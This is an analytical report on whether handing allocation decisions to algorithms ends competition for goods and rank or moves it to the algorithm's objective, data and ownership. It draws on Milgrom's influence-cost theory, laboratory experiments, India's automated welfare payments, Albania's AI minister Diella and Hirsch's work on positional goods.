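# Does handing allocation to machines remove status competition or move it elsewhere?

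## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Allocation means deciding who gets a scarce thing, such as a job, a payment, a seat in parliament or a donor organ. Managers, officials, doctors and committees traditionally made these decisions, but over the past century governments and firms have handed many of them to fixed formulas and later to software. This has revived an old argument about whether people stop competing for scarce things when a machine hands them out.

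Work rosters are an everyday example. In shops and restaurants, a supervisor used to decide who worked which hours, so staff who wanted the good shifts had reason to flatter the supervisor. Many employers now buy software that assigns the shifts. This might end the flattery, since nobody can charm a program. However, in *The Structuring Work of Algorithms*, the technology researcher danah boyd (2023) argues that although designers could build such software around the hours workers prefer, the employers who buy it want tools that maximize their own interests. The resulting rosters, boyd writes, often leave few workers with enough hours to qualify for benefits, limit the contact between colleagues that might lead to a union, and change at short notice. The essay gives no figures on how common this is, and its source for the point is an explainer from Data & Society, the research institute that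 boyd founded.

In this report, the removal claim is the view that machine allocation ends much of the struggle over position and power. The relocation claim is the view that the struggle moves to the machine's objective, its data or who controls it.

### The administration of things

The removal claim is older than computers. Writers usually trace it to the French utopian socialist Henri de Saint-Simon, whom they credit with a phrase about replacing the government of persons with the administration of things. The media historian Ben Kafka found in *The Administration of Things* that the phrase came from Saint-Simon's disciple Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1822 that "the government of things replaces that of men". Comte opposed arbitrary power, whether exercised by a king or by a whole people. He expected a science of society to discover laws that would prescribe the right action for each period.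 Political conflict would then end because no decision would depend on will alone.

Engels, in *Anti-Dühring*, passed the idea on to the socialist movement and credited it to Saint-Simon. Rule over men would become "an administration of things and a direction of processes of production". But Engels's reasoning differs from Comte's. He argued that the state exists to hold down an exploited class. Once society owns the means of production, there is no such class, so the state loses its purpose and dies out. The conflict ends first, for reasons unrelated to administrative technique, and only administration remains. An employer who installs scheduling software in an otherwise unchanged firm has changed the administration without first ending the conflict.

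Isaiah Berlin, whose 1958 Oxford lecture Kafka quotes, stated the condition more generally. Where people agree on ends, the only questions left are about means, and these are "capable of being settled by experts or machines". Berlin was warning against assuming such agreement. The removal claim is most defensible when limited to disputes about means. A machine can settle those, but whoever picks its objective while people still disagree about ends has taken a side. Raymond Aron objected on different grounds. He argued that the totalitarian states had shown that a government that wants to administer all objects must also control all individuals.

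Stafford Beer, a British consultant, gave the idea a physical design. He worked in management cybernetics, which applied the study of control and communication in machines and organisms to running firms. In *Project Cybersyn*, Medina describes Beer's "Liberty Machine", a set of operations rooms where computers would filter live data so that officials could act on a problem as soon as they learned of it. Beer wanted a government in which "competent information is free to act", with expert knowledge guiding policy instead of bureaucratic politics. He got the chance to try this in Chile with Project Cybersyn, a computer and telex network for state-run industry. His hope was narrower than Engels's, because the Liberty Machine was meant to reduce rivalry and delay inside a government and depended on officials already agreeing on what counted as a problem.

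The most literal recent version of the claim comes from Albania, where Prime Minister Edi Rama announced in September 2025 that Diella, an AI avatar with the title of minister, would manage and award all public tenders. The Star's *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* (2025) gives the argument for a bot, which is that it would be impervious to bribes, threats and attempts to curry favour. These are all forms of influence activity, which uses effort or money to sway a decision-maker and produces nothing else of value. If the decision-maker cannot respond, the effort is wasted and people should stop making it.

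Nobody has yet tested this in Albania, because the handover has not visibly happened. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, reported that Diella was technically still a chatbot, and an IT expert whom Shehu interviewed knew of no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. In November 2026 the avatar presented a video message about centralized procurement, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Prosecutors have accused senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), Diella's development was not among those tenders, and nobody had been indicted as of August. The affair is therefore not evidence that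 machine allocation fails to stop corruption, but it does bear on who would control the machine, since AKSHI also runs the state's databases, IT systems and procurement processes. Alfapress' *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, reposting a New York Times report, raised the worry that someone could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption, or supply it with inaccurate data.

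### The case for relocation

That worry is a specific case of the relocation claim, and boyd gives the general argument. Algorithms run on data, and people choose what to record and what to leave out. Once an algorithm decides something important, anyone who wants a better result has a reason to try to influence the data instead of the official who used to decide. Publishing the algorithm does not prevent this, because even a fully transparent procedure gives a skewed answer when the records are skewed. Algorithms, in boyd's words, "simply reconfigure the site of manipulation". The essay's main example is the formula for dividing seats in Congress among the states. Legislators adopted it in 1929 to stop their own quarrels, and boyd argues that it moved the politics into the census.

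Congress was attempting depoliticization, which means taking a decision out of open dispute, in fact or only in appearance. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade, is mostly about the appearance. It describes algorithms as a cross between a bureaucracy and a market, because they put people into categories and keep adjusting who gets what as people respond. Bureaucratic categories tended to treat people as the same, whereas algorithms often rank them one by one, according to some version of merit, and so make them compete. On their account, hierarchy survives but is harder to see, because companies choose what the system maximizes while the ranking looks like the neutral result of everyone's own behaviour.

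If boyd is right, an observer should find new fights over the data, but if Farrell and Fourcade are right, the observer may find very few, because the people on the losing side cannot see what to fight. If the two arguments are combined carelessly, no observation can refute them, because a protest about data counts as relocation and the absence of protest counts as hidden hierarchy. Defenders of the removal claim can make their position just as hard to refute by treating every quiet period as success and blaming every dispute on poor implementation. Neither essay measures how much effort went into the old contest or goes into the new one. A dispute over the census once a decade could take much less effort than a dispute over every seat, in which case relocation would still be an improvement.

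### Goods, rank and power

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing goods, rank and status competition. Goods are the things allocated, such as hours, money or a kidney. Rank is a person's place relative to other people. Status competition is effort spent on ranking above others, whether for its own sake or for what rank brings. Goods and rank overlap in positional goods, such as a spot at the front of a queue, whose value depends on having more of them, or a better place, than others.

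Power is a broader concept, which the philosopher Seth Lazar defines roughly as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) argues that the systems through which people now deal with one another give whoever designs or deploys them power over users, and give some users power over others. For allocation, the most important kind is the power to set the rules and later change them.

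In a hypothetical café, all eight staff want Saturdays off, and the owner installs a program that rotates free Saturdays equally. The staff no longer compete for this good, and pleading with the owner no longer helps. They can still compete for rank, by trying to become shift leader or the person the regulars ask for. The owner also keeps the power to change the rule, and could replace the program next month with one that gives free Saturdays to whoever sells the most. Rank would then determine who gets the good, and the staff would compete for Saturdays again by trying to outsell each other.

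### The parts of an allocator

The café's program looks like a single object, but people can fight over it in at least five places.

| Part | What it settles | A dispute about it in the café |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The quantity or ordering that the allocator maximizes or follows | Should the roster cut wage costs or suit the staff? |
| Input data | The recorded facts about people or firms from which the allocator computes its decision | Who really made the sale that the till credited to a colleague? |
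| Rule | The procedure that turns the data into a decision | How much should a year of service count against a month of good sales? |
| Exceptions and appeals | Who may depart from the result, and how a person can challenge it | May the owner swap a shift for a parent with a sick child? |
| Ownership | Who can inspect, change or switch off the allocator | Does the owner, the software company or the staff control the settings? |

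The objective and the rule are easy to confuse, but two people can agree that the roster should suit the staff and still disagree about the points formula meant to achieve it. Exceptions matter because they restore discretion, a decision-maker's freedom to choose among outcomes that the rules allow. An owner who can override any shift is still acting as a supervisor, so the staff still have a reason to flatter the owner. Appeals can attract much rougher pressure than flattery. IntelliNews reports that prosecutors in the Albanian investigation suspect a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders.

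Workplace software often combines all five parts in one product. Algorithmic management is software that assigns, monitors, evaluates or pays workers in place of a human manager, so the firm that owns it also picks the objective, collects the data and hears the complaints. Other systems only advise. In one of Lazar's examples, a judge consults a risk score before deciding whether to grant bail. The judge still makes the decision, so people have as much reason as before to try to sway the judge.

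### Four tests

The two claims make predictions that can be checked against a case, mainly by asking four questions.

1. Did total effort spent on the contest fall? The count has to include lobbying, flattery, bribes, form-filling and lawsuits at every part of the allocator. If staff stop courting the supervisor and spend the same hours disputing their sales records, nothing has been saved.
2. Did conflict appear at another part? Timing matters, and so do the parties. A quarrel about the data that began years before the machine arrived did not move there from anywhere.
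3. Who gained or lost the ability to take part? Anyone can argue with a supervisor. Arguing with a statistical model usually takes a specialist, and Farrell and Fourcade note that even the specialists often cannot explain systems they designed themselves.
4. Did people go on competing for rank? A machine may share out the good and leave the pecking order untouched, or it may publish a new one. It may also threaten the standing of the people it replaces. Farrell and Fourcade mention judges, journalists and police officers who resisted algorithms in their work, some of them because they saw a threat to their status.

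The answers need to be read together. A fall in total effort supports the removal claim if the same people can still take part. If effort fell because half of them no longer can, the contest has narrowed, and neither claim describes that well. If the same parties direct as much effort as before at a new part of the machine, for the same stakes, the competition has moved.

### Why quiet proves little

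Counting protests, lawsuits and angry speeches before and after the machine arrives would mislead in both directions, although it would be simpler. The avatar Diella had not awarded a single tender when Rama presented it to parliament, yet IntelliNews reports that opposition members banged on their desks and shouted until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

A lack of protest is harder to interpret. Until the 1970s American lenders routinely judged borrowers by race, gender or neighbourhood. Redlining, the practice of marking off poor and mostly Black districts as bad risks, was visible on a map, and the people inside the line knew who else was affected. After the law forbade this kind of discrimination, lenders turned to individual credit scores, which gave low-scoring borrowers no such map to point to. Farrell and Fourcade argue that the scores made it harder to contest a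 classification or to act against it together, and that machine learning made it harder still by using signals as faint as a phone's average battery level. Some of the lack of protest may be real satisfaction, since a person whom redlining would have shut out can now earn a good score, but their essay gives no way to tell how much.

Lazar's definition of power draws on an older debate among political scientists about this problem. In the late 1950s, Robert Dahl looked for power in open decisions by asking whose view prevailed. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in 1962 that the powerful can also keep a grievance from coming up for decision. Steven Lukes later added that they can shape what people want, so that no grievance forms. Counting open disputes therefore detects only the kind of power Dahl described.

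To tell consent from exclusion, it helps to check whether people know that a system has classified them and whether they have a practical way to object. If both are true and few people object, their silence is reasonable evidence that they accept the result. Otherwise it is very weak evidence. Even this check fails in the case Lukes describes, because people who have learned to want what they are given will not object, however good the appeals process is.

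## How fixed rules can reduce the fight over who gets what

The best argument that handing allocation to machines removes status competition comes from economists who study organizations. It applies to any decision-maker whom nobody can sway, whether or not that is a machine. In *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, Paul Milgrom (1988) argued that an efficient organization should sometimes deny its managers the freedom to decide.

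### Why discretion invites lobbying

Milgrom's model starts from a gap in employment contracts, which fix pay but seldom compensate workers for managers' later decisions, such as who gets a promotion or who moves to a worse office. If workers could change jobs without losing anything, they could leave after a bad decision. Usually they would lose a good deal, so they have a reason to try to influence the decision instead.

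Lobbying takes time that the worker could spend producing something. Antonelli (2014), in *Organizational Governance*, describes a variant of the model in which a favourable decision brings the worker a fixed bonus, and each hour of lobbying raises the chance of getting it. Suppose the bonus is worth 1,000 and an hour of lobbying adds two percentage points to the chance. That hour is worth 20 to the worker, who will keep lobbying until another hour would cost more than 20 in lost pay. If seniority alone decides who gets the bonus, lobbying adds nothing, so the worker spends the time working instead.

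An organization has to weigh the work lost to lobbying against what it gains from a manager's judgment. When two equally good clerks both badly want the desk by the window, the firm earns the same whoever gets it. A manager's careful decision gains the firm nothing, and the clerks' campaigning takes hours away from their work, so the firm should draw lots or go by seniority. But a manager should use judgment to choose a head of safety, because the wrong person could do far more harm than any amount of lobbying. Milgrom therefore recommends limiting discretion above all for decisions that matter a great deal to individuals and little to the organization.

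Managers can rarely stop lobbying by refusing to listen, as Milgrom and John Roberts explain in a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy*, edited by Alt and Shepsle (1990). A manager may promise to promote whoever produces most, but when the post falls vacant, the candidate with the best credentials may look like the better choice, and the manager will want to break the promise. Staff foresee this and polish their credentials at the expense of their current work. Managers also depend on their staff for information, and the people who know most about a decision are often the ones it affects. As long as the manager keeps the right to intervene, a promise to ignore lobbying is not credible.

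Milgrom and Roberts identify three losses from fights over allocation: the time people waste, the bad decisions that follow from distorted information, and the inefficiency of the rules an organization adopts to prevent the other two. The third is easy to overlook when a machine takes over, but a roster program that workers can't sway with flattery may also give them no way to report a sick child.

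Antonelli takes this objection further. People who lobby also supply facts, and a manager can know everything a rule takes into account and more. In Antonelli's model, the manager can check those facts at a cost, and discretion always leaves the organization better off. But this result assumes that the manager serves the organization's goals and that someone can verify the lobbyists' claims. Milgrom and Roberts have harder cases in mind, such as the US Congress trying to work out how much of a military budget request reflects real need and how much reflects rivalry between the services.

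### What a closed door costs

Powell (2013), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, works out when a decision-maker is better off not listening to others at all. In the simplest case, a boss makes two decisions that a second manager can only try to influence. Both want the decisions to fit the circumstances, but they disagree by a fixed amount about what would fit best. Neither can observe the circumstances directly, so they rely on shared evidence, such as a consumer survey. The second manager can spend time skewing this evidence, for example by rephrasing the survey questions.

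The boss expects the tilt in the survey and subtracts it, so in equilibrium the tilt misleads nobody. The second manager would still lose by stopping, because the boss would keep subtracting the expected tilt and mark down an honest survey too far. The tilt equals 2 × α × Δ × φ, where α is how much the second manager cares about the decisions, Δ is the size of the disagreement, and φ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the boss gives to the survey. The loss from tilting is half the square of the tilt.

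Under a closed-door policy there is no survey, so the tilting stops, but the boss must decide on prior knowledge alone. Suppose both managers care equally (α = 1), the survey is as reliable as the boss's prior knowledge (φ = 0.5), and the boss's prior estimate has a variance of 0.25. If the disagreement is 1, the tilt is 1 and causes a loss of 0.5. Closing the door avoids that loss but makes the decisions worse by 0.25, so the boss should close it. If the disagreement is only 0.5, the tilt causes a loss of 0.125, which is less than the 0.25 lost by closing the door, so the boss should keep listening. Rigid rules therefore suit places where people disagree sharply and the decision-maker already knows a good deal.

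A fixed rule is also hard to maintain. Once it has discouraged lobbying, everyone would gain from reviewing the evidence at the last minute, but if people expect that review, they start lobbying again. Powell mentions several ways for a boss to stay committed, including keeping an overfull schedule, deciding before the information arrives, and delegating the decision to an official who strictly follows the rules. A program that cannot receive pleas also keeps the rule fixed, provided nobody can persuade its owner to override it.

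Surveys have found that firms with rigid management practices tend to perform worse. In Powell's model, sharp internal disagreement could cause both the poor results and the rigid rules. If so, forcing these firms to loosen their rules would make them perform even worse. Comparing offices that use automated rules with offices that do not would have the same problem, so experiments are more useful here.

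### A test in the laboratory

Corgnet, Martin and colleagues (2015) simulated small offices in a laboratory for *On the Merit of Equal Pay*. The 248 participants worked in groups of one manager and three employees for five ten-minute periods. They earned money for their group by adding up tables of 36 numbers, and could browse the internet instead. The manager always received 40% of the group's earnings. In some groups the manager chose how to divide the other 60% among the employees, and in others each employee received 20%.

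In half of the groups, employees could also press a button that exaggerated their output on the manager's screen. Each press froze their own screen for 30 seconds, so trying to influence the manager took time away from work, as in Milgrom's model. Average earnings per group and period were as follows.

| | Manager divides the pay | Equal pay |
|---|---|---|
| Employees cannot exaggerate | $18.62 | $16.34 |
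| Employees can exaggerate | $16.25 | $17.64 |

Where the manager divided the pay, the chance to exaggerate cut output by 12.7%. Frozen screens took up less than 5% of employees' time, so most of the loss must have had another cause. Corgnet and colleagues attribute part of it to weaker incentives, because managers who distrusted the numbers tied pay less closely to them. As the theory predicts, the advantage of discretion shrank when people could lobby. But the $1.39 lead of equal pay in the bottom row was not statistically significant, so the experiment supports that prediction more firmly than the claim that a fixed rule outperforms discretion.

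Taking away the manager's discretion reduced influence activity without ending it. In an average period, 55% of employees exaggerated their output when the manager set the pay, and 36% still did so under equal pay, when exaggerating could not raise their earnings. Some may have done it out of curiosity, though the behaviour did not fade over the five periods. Corgnet and colleagues suggest that people wanted to look better than their colleagues in the manager's eyes. If so, the fixed rule ended the competition for money but left one for rank, which also took time away from work.

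### The fight over the rule itself

Somebody still has to choose the rule, and Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that a general rule raises the stakes of that choice because it settles many cases at once. Economists often study such fights with a lottery contest, in which each rival spends money or effort and wins with a probability equal to their share of the total. If a rival spends x, all rivals together spend S, and the prize is worth V, the rival expects to gain V × x/S − x. Each rival raises x until one more unit of spending adds exactly one unit to expected winnings. With n equal rivals, each spends V(n−1)/n², for a total of V(n−1)/n.

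If the same five rivals compete over each of 100 decisions worth 10 each, every decision attracts 10 × 4/5 = 8 in spending, for a total of 800. A single rule could instead settle all 100 decisions in favour of whoever wins the fight over it.

| What people fight over | Prize | Contestants | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate decisions | 10 each | 5 for each | 800 |
| One rule for all 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 800 |
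| One rule for all 100 | 1,000 | 2 organized groups | 500 |
| One rule, with half the benefits already shared out | 500 | 5 | 400 |

If the same five rivals compete over the rule, it doesn't reduce total spending, because spending rises in proportion to the prize, so the relocation claim is correct. Total spending falls to 500 when only two groups contest the rule, whether they represent all five rivals or have shut three of them out. The drop reflects effort saved through organization only if the groups represent all five; otherwise, fewer rivals are competing.

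Keeping people out can also be expensive. If contesting the rule required specialist advice costing 50 per rival, four of the five would still find it worthwhile. They would spend 750 on the contest and 200 on advice, for a total of 950, which is more than the original 800.

These sums assume that the rivals are equally strong, value the prize equally and do not mind risk, that each group acts as one, and that all the spending is wasted. They also assume that the winner takes everything and that everyone knows in advance whom the rule will favour. The last assumption matters most. Milgrom and Roberts argue that people may spend little on fights over rules if they settle the rules long before applying them, when nobody can yet tell who will gain. For example, two clerks have little to argue about if they agree on a seniority rule before either is hired.

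They add that this works only if changing the rules is slow and difficult or requires near-unanimous consent. Software often fails that condition because its owner can change the settings overnight, after everyone has learned who gains from each setting.

### Automatic payments in India

The best field evidence comes from India's rural employment scheme, which promises every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2020), in *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs*, studied a change in how the state of Bihar sent wage money to village councils. Under the old system, a council received an advance and asked for more when the money ran out. Officials at two higher levels had to approve the request, and refilling an account took three months on average. Village heads estimated that scheme officials took 21–30% of programme spending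 in unofficial "taxes".

In the year before the reform, Bihar told district officials to send money whenever a council's balance fell below 100,000 rupees. Nothing enforced this rule, the officials ignored it, and the bargaining continued. The reform then removed the district officials' discretion by automating the transfers. When a village official entered the names of people who had worked, the entry automatically triggered a transfer of their wages.

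The state introduced the new system in 69 randomly chosen blocks (groups of village councils) and kept the old one in another 126. Together, the blocks had 33 million inhabitants. Over seven months, spending was 24% lower in the reformed blocks, but a separate household survey found no drop in the work people had done. The share of listed households that researchers could not find in a census fell by 5%, which suggests fewer invented workers. Scheme officials' median declared wealth was 14% lower. Santhosh Mathew, one of the paper's five co-authors, had helped design the reform as a senior state official, but the results rest on several independent sets of records.

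The gains went to the treasury, and Banerjee and colleagues found no rise in workers' incomes. In the first months, workers waited 70 days to be paid under the old system, according to the survey, and the reform added another 46. The new system made it riskier to invent a worker, because auditors could now check names soon after the work. But it did little to stop officials from adding days to a real worker's record, and the number of days reported per household did not fall.

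The officials who lost their say over the money fought the reform by putting intense pressure on the state government, citing lower spending and slower payments as proof that it was wrecking the scheme. The survey that could have been used to check this claim was unfinished, and the state abandoned the reform after seven months. In 2015, partly because of the full results, the central government introduced a similar system nationwide. Spending on wages fell by 19% as districts adopted it and stayed lower for several years. Conflict did move to who controls the system, but nobody measured how much effort went into it, so the size of the shift is unknown.

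A second reform, in Andhra Pradesh, did more for workers. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, evaluated smartcards that stored fingerprints so that people could collect wages and pensions from a bank's agent in their own village. The trial covered 157 subdistricts with 19 million people and ran for about two years. Although only half of the payments had switched to the new system by the end, household earnings from the employment scheme rose by 24% with no increase in government spending, and the share of money lost before it reached workers fell by 12.7 percentage points. Workers received their wages six to ten days sooner. Among those who had used the cards for the scheme, 90% preferred them to the old system.

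Local officials in Andhra Pradesh resisted in much the same way as those in Bihar. They tried to influence who became a payment agent, or to delay the cards by citing problems for recipients. Muralidharan and colleagues report that senior officials gave the project priority and considerable resources, which may help explain why it survived.

The Andhra Pradesh system also let villagers without a card collect their money with the old paperwork. A system without such exceptions turns away some people with a valid claim. The same three economists later studied a stricter system in Jharkhand, where recipients of subsidized food had to prove their identity by fingerprint. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), they found that the requirement alone did not reduce theft, but it cut benefits by about a tenth for people who had not previously linked an official ID. When the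 state began using the fingerprint records to decide how much grain to send to shops, theft fell sharply, but genuine recipients also received less.

All three reforms automated payments or identity checks, and none let a machine choose who deserved help. In Bihar, an estimated 77% of households that wanted work under the scheme could not get it in 2009–10, and the new payment system left village officials in charge of handing out the jobs. The trials therefore provide good evidence that automation can reduce officials' opportunities to take a cut, but much less evidence about competition among villagers.

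### Whether people resent a machine less

People might also fight less because a machine's decision hurts less. Sally Blount tested a version of this idea in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (1995), using a game in which one player is offered a share of a sum of money and can accept it or leave both players with nothing. Participants would accept much smaller shares when they believed the offer was set by chance than when they believed it came from a person who would profit from it. Evidently, people reject unfair offers partly to punish the intention behind them.

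Unlike a roulette wheel, a roster program has an owner who chose its objective and may profit from the result, so workers who know this have someone to blame. *Ruled by Robots*, by Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan, came closer to the real situation with an online experiment in which either a person or an algorithm redistributed earnings among participants. More than 60% preferred the algorithm as decision-maker, yet participants rated the decisions more favourably when a person had made them. They also reacted badly to any division that fitted no recognizable principle of fairness. Their ratings depended mainly on their own material interest and their own idea of what was fair.

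*Targeting the Poor* (2012), by Vivi Alatas, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues, describes a trial in 640 Indonesian villages that compared ways of choosing who would receive a cash payment. In some villages the government used a formula that estimated each household's consumption from its assets. In others the villagers met and ranked every household from richest to poorest, and a third group of villages combined the two methods. The formula was somewhat better at finding people who lived on less than two dollars a day, but people can manipulate its inputs, as officials in Colombia did with that country's poverty scores.

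The researchers found that capture by the village elite did not explain the meetings' lower accuracy, although having neighbours rank one another aloud would seem to invite both elite capture and status competition. The villagers seemed to have a different idea of poverty, which the consumption measure did not reflect, and they were more satisfied with their own lists than with the formula's.

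## Why rank stays scarce when goods are allocated by machine

With twice the budget, the Indonesian government could have paid twice as many households, whether it chose them by formula or by village meeting. But only a tenth of households can be among the richest tenth of their village, whatever the budget. Producing more of a good lets an allocator hand out more of it, but a person can still move up a ranking only if someone else moves down.

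In "The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity", a chapter of his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, the economist Fred Hirsch argued that no amount of economic growth could satisfy the desire for distinction, exclusive access or positions of leadership. His son Donald Hirsch, looking back at this work in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*, recalls an example from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). When MIT announced that it would put its course materials online for free, it stressed that this was not the same as an MIT education, which remained open only to the few who paid a large fee to study there.

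### What a machine cannot make more of

Hirsch coined the term "positional good" but never defined it clearly. In *What is a positional good*, the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal (2025) concludes that Hirsch meant scarce goods whose supply, at least for some years, can increase little or not at all without a loss of quality. The limit can have several causes. Nobody can produce another Old Master, a holiday spot is no longer undiscovered once enough tourists find it, and a status symbol stops conferring status once everybody has it.

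Economists now mostly follow Robert Frank, who uses "positional goods" for goods that people value largely by comparison with others of the same kind. Tyssedal suggests calling Hirsch's positional goods "fixed supply goods" to avoid confusion. The two kinds overlap at the top of any ranking, where arithmetic limits the number of places.

People would compete for goods in fixed supply even if nobody cared about status. Someone may want a house by the sea just to swim, but in a market the house goes to the highest bidder, so buyers have to out-earn one another. Similarly, as more people apply for good jobs, employers ask for more qualifications, and applicants study longer for the same number of posts.

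A machine could end some of these races. If it assigned weeks at the seaside by lottery, a higher income or another diploma wouldn't improve anyone's chances. Donald Hirsch considers giving every Londoner a yearly voucher for the same amount of crowded road space. He adds that letting people trade the vouchers would be more efficient, but poorer residents would then probably sell theirs, and income would again decide who drives.

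A lottery does not work for rank. If a school chose its best pupil by drawing lots, the winner would get the title, but nobody would think more highly of the winner's work.

### How spending on rank cancels out

*Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) describes "expenditure arms races" over positional goods. Suppose two equally good candidates want the same job, which is worth 100 to each of them. Each can spend 30 on a smarter suit. The better-dressed candidate gets the job, and if they are equally well dressed, each has an even chance, worth 50. The suit's comfort is worth another 10 to its wearer, with or without the job. The table shows each candidate's expected gain.

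| | The rival keeps the old suit | The rival buys a new suit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old suit | 50 | 0 |
| Buy a new suit | 80 | 30 |

Buying leaves a candidate 30 better off whatever the rival does, so both buy. The two purchases cancel out, so their chances are the same as before. Each candidate ends up with 30 instead of 50, because only 10 of the 30 each spent comes back as comfort.

Buying a suit always gains a candidate half the value of the job, at a net cost of 20, so candidates buy suits only if the job is worth more than 40. Suppose the job's value of 100 consists of higher pay and the pride of beating a rival, and an allocator now pays everyone the same, leaving only the pride. If pride accounted for 30 of the 100, neither candidate buys a suit. If it accounted for 60, both still buy one, and they waste as much as before.

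People care more about relative position for some goods than for others. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* quotes a 2007 Swedish survey in which relative position mattered a great deal for income and cars, but not for leisure and car safety. Frank's argument depends on such differences, because people who compete over cars have less time and money left for things their neighbours do not compare.

Both candidates would gain from a truce over suits, but in other status races some people would lose from one. *Cardinal Sins* presents a model of conspicuous consumption in which a planner who maximized total welfare could leave the rich worse off than the race did, because they would have to pay for the harm their spending does to people below them. The rich would therefore have a reason to fight a machine with this objective.

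Other economists think the problem is smaller than Hirsch and Frank suggest. *Assume the Positional*, a comment on Frank, accepts that positional scarcity is real but argues that various mechanisms reduce the waste. *Are there social limits to growth*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, questions whether richer societies seek more status. As people consume more, extra consumption may lose its appeal faster than extra status does, but price changes can more than offset this.

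### Whether people will pay for rank alone

How much an allocator can achieve by equalizing pay depends on how much people value rank apart from its rewards. Huberman, Loch and Önçüler (2004), in *Status as a Valued Resource*, tested this with a game in which winning applause cost money. An earlier version of the paper describes the game as played by 80 American students. Each player in a group of four received 30 cards and chose how many to hand in. The experimenter shuffled the group's cards and drew one, and its owner won the first round. The winner then entered a lottery for $20, with a 1 in 30 chance of winning for each card they had kept. Handing in more cards therefore raised a player's chance of winning the first round but lowered their chance of winning the lottery if they got that far.

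For 36 of the students, the experimenter announced who had won the first round and encouraged the rest of the group to congratulate the winner. These students handed in 17.72 cards on average, compared with 16.09 among the 44 who played without an announcement. If everyone in a group handed in the average number of cards, the winner's chance of getting the $20 was 41% with the announcement and 46% without it, so the group gave up about $1.09 in expected winnings for the congratulations.

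Even without applause, the students handed in more cards than they should have if they cared only about money. A player who hands in x cards while the three others hand in y each can expect to win 20 × x/(x + 3y) × (30 − x)/30 dollars. When all four make their best choice against the others, each hands in 90/7, or about 13 cards. Huberman and colleagues suggest that winning the first round itself carries some status, but the students may also have misjudged the odds.

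The increase came entirely from the men, whose average rose from 16.68 to 19.70 cards, while the women's barely changed. The small sample makes this weak evidence about men and women in general. In the 2004 article, players in each of five national cultures gave up some money for status, and they did so more in cultures that accept larger differences in power.

In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013) ran a contest with no prize money and gave players ways to cheat. The players were 585 students in France, who worked in groups of three on a dull decoding task. Everyone earned one euro per two-minute round, even if they read the magazines provided instead of working. Some players saw only their own score, and others saw how all three had done. In two further versions, players could spend part of their wage after each round, either to add points to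 their own score or to remove points from the others. The average scores per round were as follows.

| | Score from work | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 23.15 | 23.15 |
| Ranking | 28.84 | 28.84 |
| Ranking, and players can buy points | 28.14 | 28.99 |
| Ranking, and players can remove others' points | 25.51 | 25.09 |

The ranking alone raised output by a quarter, so competition for rank is not always wasteful. Allowing sabotage then wiped out most of the gain. Only 7% of players sabotaged anyone in a given round, but 35% did so at least once in ten rounds, usually to overtake the person just above them. Players who never sabotaged anyone also worked less, even when nobody had attacked them.

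On average, saboteurs gave up a fifth of their wage for the round. This was only 20 cents, too little to show that people would spend a fifth of a real salary on rank. Players could also see how often their new group members had come first or last in earlier rounds, so saboteurs may have paid partly to look good to strangers.

### When money buys less

Outside the laboratory, rank usually brings rewards. In the Soviet Union, the state set most prices and kept many of them so low that shops ran out, so having money did not guarantee getting the goods. People relied on *blat*, the use of personal connections to get scarce goods or get round official procedures. For example, a shop assistant might put aside good meat for a dentist, who would later treat the assistant's child without a wait. When the sociologist Alena Ledeneva interviewed people about these exchanges for *Russia's Economy of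 Favours* (1998), they tended to describe their own deals as helping a friend and other people's as *blat*.

Senior officials needed favours less because their posts gave them access to goods. Hedrick Smith, who reported from Moscow for the New York Times in the early 1970s, described in *The Russians* (1976) a network of special shops where the elite could buy food and imported goods that ordinary shops lacked. One had a sign that read "Bureau of Passes". A post was therefore worth more than its salary, and an official who lost the post could also lose the shop, clinic and country house that came with it.

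The Soviet case is good evidence that when money matters less, people may compete over connections and official posts instead. It is weaker evidence that people want rank for its own sake, since they often used connections (*blat*) to get food, medicine and other necessities. A machine that made those goods plentiful would have removed much of the reason for *blat*, but somebody would still have had to decide who got the best country houses.

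### Many ladders and hidden rankings

The philosopher Robert Nozick offered a more hopeful view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He agreed that self-esteem depends on comparison, and that nobody takes pride in something everyone can do. But people differ in many ways, and they can give most weight to whatever they do well. A society could therefore avoid large differences in self-esteem if its members disagreed about which abilities matter most.

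More people can be in the top tenth of something when there are many ladders. If there are ten, and people's places on them are independent, then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of people are in the top tenth of at least one. With 20 ladders, 88% are. The real figures are probably lower, because wealth, education and health tend to go together. A high place also brings status only if other people care about the ladder. The champion of a small chess club may be proud of the title, but it will not help them outbid others for a house by the sea.

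Nozick also warned that if a society removes one difference, such as income, people have fewer measures of status to choose from, and the remaining ones may matter more. By the same reasoning, an allocator that bases everything on a single score for each person would harm self-esteem more than one that uses separate criteria for separate goods.

Hiding the ranking may also reduce competition, but the evidence is mixed. Charness and colleagues found that players did no work in 8% of cases when they could not see a ranking, compared with 0.6% when they could. But they also cite a field experiment by Iwan Barankay in which telling salespeople their rank reduced their effort because some ranked lower than they had expected.

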